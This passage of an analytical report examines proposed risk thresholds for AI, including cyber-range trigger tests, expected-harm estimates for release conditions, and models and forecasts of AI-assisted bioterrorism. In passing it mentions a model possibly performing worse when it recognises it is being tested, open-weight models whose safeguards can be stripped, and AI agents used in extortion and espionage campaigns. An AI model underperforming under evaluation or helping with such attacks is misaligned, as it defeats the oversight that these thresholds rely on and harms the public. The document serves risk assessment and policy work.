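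But the formula counts only extra attempts, which biases the estimate downward because existing criminals could use the same AI system. If their attempts also succeeded at the rates in the first six rows, the added harm in those rows would be about $164 billion instead of $67.65 billion.

### Who gets access

To compare release conditions, Anterola and colleagues multiply the added harm by a measure of exposure, which is set at 1 for public access. This multiplier depends on how many attackers get access, how much of the system's ability they can use, how many attempts they can make and how often they escape detection. A further term covers leaks, such as theft of the model. The table gives a range where the multiplier varies by type of attacker.

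| Release condition | Multiplier | Added harm, $100 billion baseline | $500 billion baseline | $1 trillion baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 2 | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45–0.60 | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers | 0.001–0.09 | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
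| Internal use | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

To keep added harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5 per cent of its level under public access (1 ÷ 67.9). The figure is 7.4 per cent if baseline cybercrime costs $100 billion a year and 0.74 per cent if it costs $1 trillion.

Together, the multipliers for vetted customers give about 0.5 per cent of public exposure, well under the limit. But the multipliers are guesses, and if the true exposure were a little over three times as high, expected harm from vetted access would exceed $1 billion at the central baseline. Anterola and colleagues therefore present 1.5 per cent as a target for auditors. To test a company's claim, auditors would need to know how often false identities pass its checks, how often users get round its safeguards and monitoring, how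 often criminals take over legitimate accounts, and how well it protects the model's weights. Some of these figures may not be publicly available.

The result for public access is more robust. At the central baseline, expected harm would fall below $1 billion only if the number of extra attempts were about 68 times smaller, so that phishing rose by 0.3 per cent instead of 20 per cent. But the $1 billion limit is only 0.2 per cent of the estimated cost of cybercrime, so almost any AI system that criminals found useful could exceed it.

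The multiplier of 2 for downloadable weights does not account for whether a developer can reverse its decision. A developer that hosts its own model can tighten safeguards or withdraw access when misuse appears. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a report by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that once a developer releases the weights, users can remove the safeguards and pass on copies, and the developer cannot undo the release. A yearly estimate treats a mistake that lasts a month the same as one that nobody can reverse.

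### Help for defenders

The $67.9 billion total is based on the assumption that defenders gain nothing from AI. To see how much this matters, Anterola and colleagues suppose that defensive AI prevents part of the added harm from the four most common kinds of attack, where they think such tools are most mature. The total falls to $55.5 billion if it prevents a quarter of that harm, $43.1 billion if it prevents half, and $30.7 billion if it prevents three quarters. Even if it prevented all of that harm, about $18.25 billion would remain, nearly all from attacks on large companies.

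This test considers only the harm that AI adds. The same defensive tools would also work against existing attacks, which cost $260 billion a year in those four categories, according to the team's figures. Cutting that by 26 per cent would offset the entire $67.9 billion. It is unknown whether defenders can achieve this, so the calculation doesn't show whether public release would raise or lower the total cost of cybercrime. Vetted access might also give defenders much of the benefit without giving criminals the same access.

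### A yearly total and a law about single incidents

Anterola and colleagues took the $1 billion from the California and New York laws, which apply it to damage from a single incident. The $67.9 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of small losses. They estimate that public access would add 1.9 million successful phishing attacks a year, each causing a $10,000 loss, far below the laws' $1 billion.

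Two kinds of attack in the calculation have an average loss above $1 billion: disruption of critical infrastructure and strategic attacks on a whole country. Together they add about $10 million a year in expected harm, or roughly one extra successful attack every 380 years. Extra attacks on software suppliers would succeed about once every three years, with an average loss of $500 million. Some of these could pass $1 billion, but the average isn't enough to tell how many. All these rates are the team's guesses, but they show that a yearly total can be a poor guide to the legal question.

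The two amounts also count different things, because the baseline includes defence spending, which is not property damage. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use $1 billion only as a rough reference point. A regulator could reasonably limit total yearly harm as well as single disasters, but it would have to justify the yearly limit separately, because neither legislature decided that $1 billion a year was the most society should tolerate.

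### The proposed trigger

The trigger is a result on a test that AISI built called The Last Ones, a cyber range, or simulated network for practising attacks. The test is a 32-step attack across four subnetworks and about 20 machines, starting after the intruder has gained access to the network. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. Under the proposal, a developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once its AI system had completed all 32 steps within a budget of 100 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes.

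Anterola and colleagues prefer this range to Cybench, one of the two benchmarks in the ransomware study, because leading systems had scored about 93 per cent on Cybench by mid-2026. They intend the trigger to be the lowest of several. Higher ones would cover finding software flaws autonomously and breaking into hardened networks from start to finish.

They chose the first full completion as the trigger because no model had managed one before 2026, and because a yes-or-no boundary is easier to defend than a success rate such as 5 per cent. They also state that the trigger does not depend on the dollar figures. Those figures could not have produced it. In their calculation, a system that never completes the range still adds $49.9 billion a year, because the common attacks do not depend on its score. A $1 billion limit would therefore have ruled out public access to much weaker systems. Koessler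 and colleagues wanted the acceptable level of risk to determine the capability threshold. Here a visible jump in test results determines it, and the calculation helps to compare release conditions.

Systems get further when they can use more tokens, so fixing the token budget makes results comparable. But a determined attacker could use more than 100 million tokens. AISI estimated that a run of that size costs about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. A run of a billion tokens would cost less than $1,000. AISI says in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that performance would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens.

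### The statistical rule

Anterola and colleagues worried that one lucky run might trigger the safeguards. They therefore require the developer to fix the number of attempts in advance, and they apply the trigger only if the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson interval is above zero. This standard method gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. With one success in n attempts, the lower end of a 95 per cent interval is the rate p at which the chance of at least one success is 2.5 per cent:

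1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025

For ten attempts, p is about 0.0025, which is small but above zero, and it stays above zero for any number of attempts. With no successes, the lower end of the interval is exactly zero. A single success is therefore enough to meet the rule, so the interval adds no protection against a chance result.

One genuine completion proves that the system can complete the attack, which may be enough for a minimum safety trigger. But the rule doesn't protect against a faulty test, such as a badly configured network with an easy way in. The chance of crossing the threshold also depends heavily on the number of attempts. A system with a true success rate of 1 per cent has about a 10 per cent chance of crossing it in ten attempts and a 63 per cent chance in 100. Fixing the number in advance stops a developer from choosing it after seeing the results, but a developer that picks a small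 number is still less likely to cross the threshold, so all developers would need to use the same number.

A rule that guarded against rare successes would require the lower end to exceed a stated rate. If that rate were 5 per cent, a system would need three successes in ten attempts. Anterola and colleagues avoided such a cut-off because someone would have to justify the rate, but someone also has to justify the number of attempts.

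The opposite error may be more serious. A system that succeeds one time in ten will fail all 10 attempts about 35 per cent of the time. Anterola and colleagues list several systems with no completions in 10 or 15 attempts as having a success rate below 5 per cent, but failing all 10 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to 31 per cent. More attempts would reduce this uncertainty at little cost to a large developer.

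### Results on the range

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have reported results on The Last Ones several times. The intervals in the table are calculated from the counts.

| Report | AI system | Full completions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
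| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| August 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% |

Both counts for GPT-5.5 come from AISI. Axios reported the first, which also appears in OpenAI's documentation, and AISI published the second without explaining the change. If AISI repeated the test, the difference could be due to chance, since a system that succeeds a quarter of the time would often produce either result. Either count would activate the trigger.

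Anterola and colleagues pair the older count for GPT-5.5 with the newer one for Mythos Preview, which makes the gap between them look larger than in either month's results. They also treat 6 of 10 as a more recent estimate for the same Mythos Preview system, although AISI had tested a newer version. Using the newer count of 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 would raise its estimated harm from $55.9 billion to $58.9 billion a year.

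By August, four closed models had completed the range, and the best two had done so in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, according to UK AISI / CAISI (2026). In the institutes' assessment, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed the attack once and reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and Moonshot AI planned to release the weights. The proposed rule would have required stronger safeguards because of that one success. This seems reasonable for a release that nobody can reverse, even though the model's true success rate could be below 1 per cent.

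With so many completions, the lowest trigger no longer separates the strongest systems. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* shows that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 came close to finishing the simulation. AISI has since built a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted route through the network. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models solved the range in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11 of 11 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 of 12, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168.

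Zero Energy comes closer to the highest trigger that Anterola and colleagues propose, but it does not show whether AI can defeat well-defended organisations. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was responding to the attack. A configuration error also let the models reach protected internal services that they should have had to break into first. Irregular's September evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. OpenAI's thresholds and the proposed highest trigger both refer to "hardened" targets, so a common rule based on them would need a measurable definition of the word.

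### The Berkeley alternative

In their January paper, Jackson and colleagues argue that many existing thresholds rely only on capability tests or narrow scenarios. They recommend estimating risk with a Bayesian network, the kind of linked diagram that Murray and colleagues used to combine their estimates, but they do not propose a particular threshold. Their case study is phishing, where AI can make messages more convincing, tailor them to their targets and increase the number sent.

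A network is useful here because these effects have common causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50 per cent chance that criminals widely adopt an AI tool. If they do, they make 2,000 attempts a year with a 4 per cent chance of success, for 80 successes. If they do not, they make 1,000 attempts with a 1 per cent chance, for ten. The average is 45 successes a year. Multiplying the average number of attempts (1,500) by the average chance of success (2.5 per cent) would give only 37.5, which is the same kind of error as mixing different experts' answers in a simulation.

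Analysts can use the same structure to update the estimate. Suppose investigators find criminals selling phishing kits that use the tool, and the chance of such a find is 60 per cent if adoption is widespread and 20 per cent if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the chance of widespread adoption rises to 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.10), or 75 per cent. Expected successes rise from 45 to 62.5, because the discovery changes the estimates of both attempts and success.

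Jackson and colleagues describe real incidents that could supply such evidence. In early 2025, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. By November, Anthropic had found a Chinese state-sponsored group using AI to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in a spying campaign. Analysts using the calculation by Anterola and colleagues would have to decide by hand which guesses to change in response to such incidents. A better score on The Last Ones changes only the estimate for attacks on large companies, so the estimate for phishing stays the same. Anterola and colleagues also add up the ten kinds of attack as if they were separate, although passwords stolen through phishing can lead to ransomware. They accept that a mature version should model these links.

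Jackson and colleagues also want thresholds to be quantitative so that people can tell when a system is getting close. Counting the steps a system completes gives a warning that a yes-or-no trigger doesn't. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 11 of the 32 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16, and neither finished. Mythos Preview then averaged 22 and finished three times. A regulator tracking these averages could have started preparing when Opus 4.6 reached 16.

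A Bayesian network still needs a probability for every link, and many of these have as little evidence behind them as the release multipliers. It is also harder to audit than a count of completed attacks, because a developer could adjust many assumptions to stay below a limit. A regulator could use a standard test to decide when a developer must undergo a review, then use a network in that review to compare public release with vetted access.

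## Estimating the risk of AI-assisted bioterrorism

Cybercrime is common enough that modellers can check some of their inputs against surveys and police reports, but bioterrorism has almost no record to check against. Nobody has yet deliberately caused an epidemic. Terrorist attacks with biological agents killed nine people in total between 1970 and 2019, according to a review cited in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025).

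Researchers have tried to quantify the risk that AI adds. Righetti, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, multiplied estimates for each step an attacker must complete. Others asked specialists to forecast the overall probability. Anterola and colleagues tried to extend their work on cyber thresholds to biology but stopped before producing an estimate. A laboratory trial published in February 2026 tested whether AI can teach novices the practical skills, as much of this work assumes.

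### A lone attacker, step by step

Righetti models attacks by one to five people who act without direction from a state or terrorist organisation and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. He chose such small groups partly because they are among the attackers least able to succeed today, which leaves AI the most room to make a difference. The model excludes states, larger groups, non-contagious agents such as anthrax, and laboratory accidents, so he suggests reading the result as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI. It splits the usual expected-harm formula into six factors:

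expected deaths a year = people × laboratory success × operational success × share who try each year × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

He compares today's risk with a scenario in which AI passes two tests. In a randomised trial, it enables an extra 10 per cent of science graduates to produce a virus about as complex as influenza within three months. It also helps such graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges scores 7 out of 9 on average. Teams using only the internet scored 3.5 in a 2023 exercise. The scenario assumes no further safeguards. In the table, an arrow marks a value that changes in the AI scenario.

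| Factor | Laboratory biology PhDs | Other science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could produce a known virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Of those, would overcome the practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

Multiplying the baseline values gives about 124,000 capable people and 0.008 attacks a year, or about one every 120 years. Righetti assumes that a fifth of attacks start an epidemic, which makes the annual risk of an epidemic 0.16 per cent. The same calculation for the AI scenario gives 1.1 million capable people, an attack about every 18 years and an annual risk of 1.1 per cent. His own estimates, from a Monte Carlo simulation, are similar, at 0.15 per cent (90 per cent range 0.02 to 1.4) for the baseline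 and 1.05 per cent (0.15 to 12.75), which he rounds to 1.0, for the AI scenario.

### Where the inputs come from

The number of people is the best-supported estimate. Righetti counted American degrees, excluded people who could not afford the equipment, and scaled the result up to the world.

He estimated the chance of laboratory success by combining two curves. The first shows how long people with violent plans keep going. Drawing on past bomb plots, research on lone attackers and a survey, he estimated that 32 per cent of those who put in a month's work carry on for three months, and 8 per cent for a year. As a sanity check, he looked at how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. The second curve shows how the chance of success grows with effort. In the survey, the median estimate for science graduates rose from 0.8 per cent after three months to 7 per cent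 after a year. Together, the curves imply that about 1 per cent succeed overall, and that 85 per cent of the successes come from people who work for at least six months. To raise the overall rate much, AI would have to help the many people who now give up sooner.

An attacker who can do the laboratory work must still obtain materials and avoid the police. Righetti estimated the chance of success at this stage using reference classes, sets of comparable past events. Individuals who sought biological agents obtained them in 10 of 48 recorded cases. Thieves succeeded in 18 of 23 sophisticated heists, but only 2 of 32 plots against American presidents since the Second World War injured the target. He estimated a success rate of around 20 per cent for the general population, then raised it because anyone who has succeeded in the laboratory is probably unusually capable.

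It is unclear how far he raised it, because he gives three different figures for people without a biology PhD: 50 per cent in the text, about 33 per cent in the executive summary's table and 26 per cent in later tables. Several tables also label the row as the share who "would still be caught", although his results make sense only if it is the share who succeed. Using 50 per cent instead of 26 raises the baseline estimate only from 0.16 to 0.20 per cent, but it raises the estimate for the AI scenario from 1.1 to 2.0 per cent, because most capable attackers in that scenario have no biology PhD.

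The share of people who would try is even harder to estimate. Past cases of terrorists who might have chosen a contagious agent suggest that about 0.01 people per million science graduates would try each year, and a comparison with assassination attempts on American presidents suggests 0.1. Survey answers for the same group ran as high as 100 per million, which Righetti thought unreasonable. Public records also miss plots that police stopped quietly. Some specialists told him that the number of people in the United States who intend to use the poison ricin is more than 30 times what public incidents suggest. Intelligence agencies may be able to narrow this range, but outside researchers probably can't.

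To estimate the chance that an attack starts an epidemic, Righetti multiplied three judgements: 40 per cent that any known virus could cause one today, 50 per cent that the attacker picks such a virus, and 80 per cent that it then spreads. This gives 16 per cent, which he rounds up to 20. Using an average for the first judgement is awkward because survey respondents fell into two camps on whether any known virus could cause an epidemic. If the sceptics are right, known viruses pose almost no risk of this kind, however many people can make them, but if the other camp is right, the risk is 2.5 times the average. Righetti gave the survey little weight here and relied on private conversations with experts, whose details he withheld as sensitive, so outsiders cannot check the 40 per cent figure.

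### What drives the increase

The second test, on attack plans, does not change Righetti's estimate of operational success. He reasons that AI's help roughly offsets the fact that the people who newly succeed in the laboratory would be less exceptional than those who succeed without AI. The whole increase in estimated risk therefore comes from laboratory success and willingness to try. The next table introduces his changes one at a time, using the central values above.

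| Changes so far | Annual risk of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16% |
| Science graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| Laboratory success also rises for PhDs and everyone else | 0.69% |
| Twice as many people without a biology PhD try | 1.14% |

A laboratory trial with science graduates would measure only the first change, which accounts for about a third of the increase. The last change, a doubling in the number of attackers, accounts for nearly half. The exact shares depend on the order in which the changes are applied, because the factors multiply. It is reasonable to expect better prospects to attract more attackers, a link that the ransomware model by Murray and colleagues did not include. But Righetti has no evidence that the number would double. One of his reviewers declined to raise it because they considered the change too speculative, and two others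 made a similar point.

Biology PhDs are about a sixth of the people who could carry out an attack today, but they account for three quarters of the attacks in the baseline estimate, because Righetti assumes they are at least ten times as likely as others to try. If AI doubled their success in the laboratory and helped nobody else, the annual risk would rise from 0.16 to 0.28 per cent, an increase that tests on novices would not detect.

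### From probability to deaths and dollars

Righetti estimates 2,000 expected deaths a year at baseline and 14,000 in the AI scenario, an increase of 12,000. Dividing the increase in deaths by the increase in probability gives the deaths per epidemic that these figures imply:

12,000 ÷ (0.0100 − 0.0015) ≈ 1.4 million

Yet the model's stated value is 2.5 million, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million. The figures differ because 2.5 million is roughly the average of a very lopsided distribution, while the headline death tolls are medians of the simulation runs. With that range and the type of distribution Righetti uses, half of all epidemics would kill fewer than about 1 million people, but a few very large ones raise the average.

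Expected deaths should be measured by the average, which would be much higher than the median. If the simulated results roughly follow the same type of curve, their averages are about four times their medians, and AI adds around 50,000 deaths a year instead of 12,000. That figure depends heavily on the worst outcomes. Righetti notes that most sources on past epidemics imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths, but only 0.4 million to 1.1 million without epidemics that kill more than 100 million.

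To express the harm in money, he multiplies deaths by $8.75 million, a figure the US government uses to value a life in cost-benefit analysis. The increase in harm then comes to about $100 billion a year, not counting economic disruption. He mentions $3 million as a possible global value for a life. The table keeps the increase in probability at 0.85 percentage points and varies the other two inputs.

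| Deaths per epidemic | Extra deaths a year | At $8.75 million a life | At $3 million a life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 850 | $7 billion | $3 billion |
| 1.4 million | 12,000 | $104 billion | $36 billion |
| 2.5 million | 21,000 | $186 billion | $64 billion |
| 10 million | 85,000 | $744 billion | $255 billion |

Righetti concludes that the AI scenario would count as severe harm under OpenAI's safety framework, which describes such harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This comparison has the same weakness as comparing yearly cybercrime losses with a law about single incidents. Any epidemic in his model kills more than 10,000 people, so it would count as severe however unlikely it was. The model adds an estimate of likelihood, but OpenAI's description, like the California and New York definitions, gives no likelihood to compare it with.

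In a further scenario, AI also helps to identify more dangerous viruses. The annual probability rises only slightly, to 1.3 per cent, but expected deaths reach 52,000 a year, mainly because Righetti assumes 10 million deaths per epidemic instead of 2.5 million. A threshold based only on the chance of an attack would reflect little of this increase in expected deaths.

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting competitions, reviewed the model and entered their own values. Their combined medians were 0.1 per cent a year at baseline and 0.6 per cent in the AI scenario, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. Among the experts alone, expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. All the reviewers had first read Righetti's reasoning and estimates, so their agreement is only weak evidence for those estimates. On some inputs, one reviewer's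 90 per cent range still did not overlap with another's. For expected deaths, the typical range spanned about three orders of magnitude.

### Forecasting the total directly

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters on the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3 per cent, and 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test of solving laboratory problems.

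In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the specialists considered 13 possible AI capabilities, and the superforecasters gave similar answers. The specialists' median estimate rose to 1.25 per cent on the assumption that AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4 per cent if two kinds of safeguard were also in place. The first would require developers to keep the weights of leading models private and protect the models against attempts to bypass their refusals. The second would legally require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check customers and orders.

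These medians imply that the safeguards would together remove about nine tenths of the added risk, but nobody has tested this forecast. The forecast also depends on every developer of a leading model keeping its weights private, including companies such as Moonshot AI, which planned to release Kimi K3's weights.

Forecasters disagreed deeply, which the medians don't show. Righetti used other answers from the same survey and found that estimates of laboratory success spanned several orders of magnitude, even after he set aside the most extreme. A later panel of 77 forecasters answered nearly the same question about 2028. Its median was again 0.3 per cent, but a quarter of the panel said 0.005 per cent or less and another quarter said 1 per cent or more, at least a 200-fold difference. The median would still be 0.3 per cent if everyone in the top quarter had said 50 per cent, so a regulator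 who worries mainly about the pessimists being right would need the whole distribution.

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. AI had probably also reached another listed capability, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

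Taken literally, the specialists' answers then put the risk at 1.5 per cent. But people who thought the result was years away may have pictured a world in which AI had also advanced quickly in many other ways, including in practical help with laboratory work. A high test score without those other advances should raise their estimates less. The later panel's forecast of 0.3 per cent, made after o3 had passed the test, fits this explanation, although the panel had a different mix of members and its question also counted outbreaks costing $1 trillion. Anyone who uses a conditional forecast to set a threshold therefore needs to ask what else the forecasters assumed would come with the test score.

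### Why there is no number for a biological threshold

In their July 2026 paper, Anterola and colleagues looked for a biological counterpart to their cyber trigger. The main obstacle was the lack of a suitable test. They wanted one that current systems had not already mastered, that several organisations accepted and that covered the whole path to an attack. The companies' wording was a smaller obstacle. At the lower level, OpenAI and Anthropic both refer to significant help for people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons, and Google DeepMind's wording is similar.

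None of the candidates met all three conditions. OpenAI acknowledged that AI had mastered the long written questions. Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test can still rise, with the best systems at about 52 per cent in 2026 and experts at about 22 per cent, but the test measures laboratory knowledge and covers only part of the path. Anthropic's trials with biology experts come closest to a full test, but nobody outside the company has replicated them. Claude Opus 4 multiplied the experts' scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below the threshold of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Opus 4.6 then seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no uncertainty ranges, so these differences may be due to chance. A model may also perform worse if it recognises that it is being tested.

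Anterola and colleagues also objected that nobody can check biological estimates against outcomes, since the number of sophisticated attacks is effectively zero. They assigned no values to the number of attempts or the harm per attack, whereas Righetti estimated both and showed how uncertain he was. Anterola and colleagues had accepted guesswork in the cyber case, but there they had a visible test result to use as the trigger.

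They do sketch what a future threshold might look like. Experts would estimate how much AI raises the chance of success at each stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates. Stronger safeguards would apply if the 90th percentile of the simulated increase passed a set level, such as a doubling, and if the gains came at the stages that now hold attackers back. A one-in-ten chance of a doubling would therefore meet the first condition. Such a rule is cautious and gives developers a reason to reduce the uncertainty, but greater disagreement among the experts could be enough to trigger it. An EU-funded consortium is working on the estimates the rule would need.

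AI companies have acted without a numerical estimate of the risk. As a precaution, Anthropic has treated its lower threshold as crossed since Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI has treated GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 as High. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 met that threshold. Adding safeguards when a developer cannot rule out a danger suits a field with poor measurements, but it leaves the developer to decide what counts as ruling the danger out.

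### Alternative routes

Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection. An attacker may have several options at two of these stages, obtaining the agent and delivering it. A model that includes only one option at each stage makes the attack look harder than it is.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two stages each offer three independent routes, and that each route works 10 per cent of the time. A model with one route per stage puts the chance of passing both stages at 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. An attacker who can try all three routes passes each stage with probability

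1 − 0.9³ = 0.271

and passes both with probability 0.271², or 7.3 per cent. The simple chain understates the risk sevenfold. It also overstates the value of a single defence. Closing one of the three routes lowers the chance of passing that stage from 27 to 19 per cent, whereas the one-route model would show an attack that can no longer happen.

The error is smaller if the attacker can make only one attempt, or if the routes tend to fail for the same reason. Righetti partly avoids it by asking how likely an attacker is to overcome the practical obstacles by any means. He also warned his reviewers that estimates for a long chain of steps tend to be too low, because people forget that anyone who reaches a late step has already shown unusual skill.

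Anterola and colleagues argue that even a large improvement in planning may add little risk while the later, physical stages remain very difficult. This is true of the absolute risk, which stays small if it starts small. But because the probabilities of success at each stage are multiplied, raising the probability at the planning stage from 20 to 80 per cent quadruples the overall probability, however hard the later stages are. The relative increase is small only if most attackers can already plan adequately. Anterola and colleagues also expect automated laboratories and specialised design software to erode the physical barriers, so they find this reassuring only for now.

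### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Active Site, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI in biology, tested the practical barrier directly. It asked 153 novices to complete laboratory tasks of the kind involved in reconstructing a virus, giving them eight weeks, the necessary materials and minimal instructions. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus several language models available in summer 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed.

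In the group with AI, 5.2 per cent (four of 77 people) completed all three core tasks, against 6.6 per cent (five of 76) in the internet-only group. A single different outcome could have made the two rates almost equal. Calculated from these counts, the 95 per cent range for AI's effect runs from a loss of about 10 percentage points to a gain of about 7. That range includes a doubling of the internet-only rate, but the 10-point improvement in Righetti's scenario falls just outside it. Pooled results across the individual tasks showed about 1.4 times as much success with AI, with a range from 0.7 to 2.6. A modest benefit therefore fits the data as well as no benefit does.

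*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the predictions that 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists made about the results before they came out. The biosecurity experts' median predictions were between those of the other two groups.

| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
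| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, perhaps because experts forget how hard the basics are for beginners. However, none of the differences between groups was statistically significant, so the table is weak evidence that general forecasters should replace specialists. It is better evidence that all three groups expected too much from both the novices and the AI. By the time the models in the trial came out, o3 had already matched virologists on a written test, but knowledge shown on a written test did not carry over to beginners' practical work.

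Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, this time knowing the trial results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Their estimates also moved closer together, but some of this may be conformity, because they had also seen one another's forecasts.

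A small revision makes sense because the trial tested only one step of an attack. It provides little evidence about people with laboratory experience, who account for most of Righetti's baseline. Eight weeks is also short if most successful attackers need at least six months, as his estimates imply. However, the participants were given their materials and didn't have to work in secret, which made their task easier than an attacker's.

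The trial remains good evidence that the language models of mid-2025 did not turn many beginners into competent laboratory workers within two months, but it cannot show what newer systems do. Anterola and colleagues list scores on the virology test of about 41 per cent for GPT-5 (August 2025) and about 52 per cent for GPT-5.5 (April 2026). The trial gives reason not to infer practical help from such scores, so only a repeat with current models would settle the question. The repeat would also need more people, because with about 75 in each group, a rise from 5 to 10 per cent would usually go undetected.

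Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters to predict the results of such repeats. The median forecast for novices with AI was 7 per cent in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030. The researchers also asked how various results would change the estimated risk, which allows a comparison with the earlier work.

| Source | Assumed ability with AI | Annual risk before | Annual risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 11% of science graduates can make a virus | 0.15% | 1.05% |
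| Forecasting Research Institute | 50% of non-experts can make influenza virus | 0.3% | 1.25% |
| Parry and colleagues | 25% of novices complete the core tasks, against 5% without AI | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Parry and colleagues | 50% of novices complete the core tasks | 0.3% | 1.3% |

Righetti estimates about as large an increase in risk from 11 per cent of graduates as the later panel does from half of all novices. The 2025 survey supports his estimate better. On the question he judged closest to his scenario, respondents' estimates of the risk rose from 0.3 to about 2 per cent, which he called largely similar to his own result. The 2 per cent figure is higher than the survey's median of 1.25 per cent for a much larger gain in ability, probably because the two figures summarise different sets of answers.

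Differences in definition explain little of the gap between Righetti's estimate and the later panel's. He counts epidemics that kill as few as 10,000 people, but on his own assumptions about 95 per cent of them would kill more than 100,000. He also leaves out accidents, which the panel included. The gap more likely arises because he applies the improvement to 220 million people and doubles the share who try. The panel may not have pictured so many people, or may have doubted that more of them would attempt an attack. The gap matters for setting a threshold. On Righetti's figures, a trial in which one graduate in nine succeeds would mean a sevenfold rise in risk, while the later panel expected the risk to slightly more than double even if a quarter of novices succeeded.

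### The 2026 survey of major AI risks

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a much wider range of harms. The institute surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would drive an event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave 70 per cent and the public 35 per cent. The experts gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035, which implies a roughly 31 per cent chance by then.

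Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. They ranked deliberate weaponisation of AI lower, alongside transport accidents. This is consistent with the biological estimates, because fifty deaths is a low threshold that many kinds of accident could reach, while bioterrorism matters mainly because of rare events that would kill thousands of times as many people.

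The survey also asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The answers depended heavily on how fast AI was assumed to advance. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert's forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
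| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

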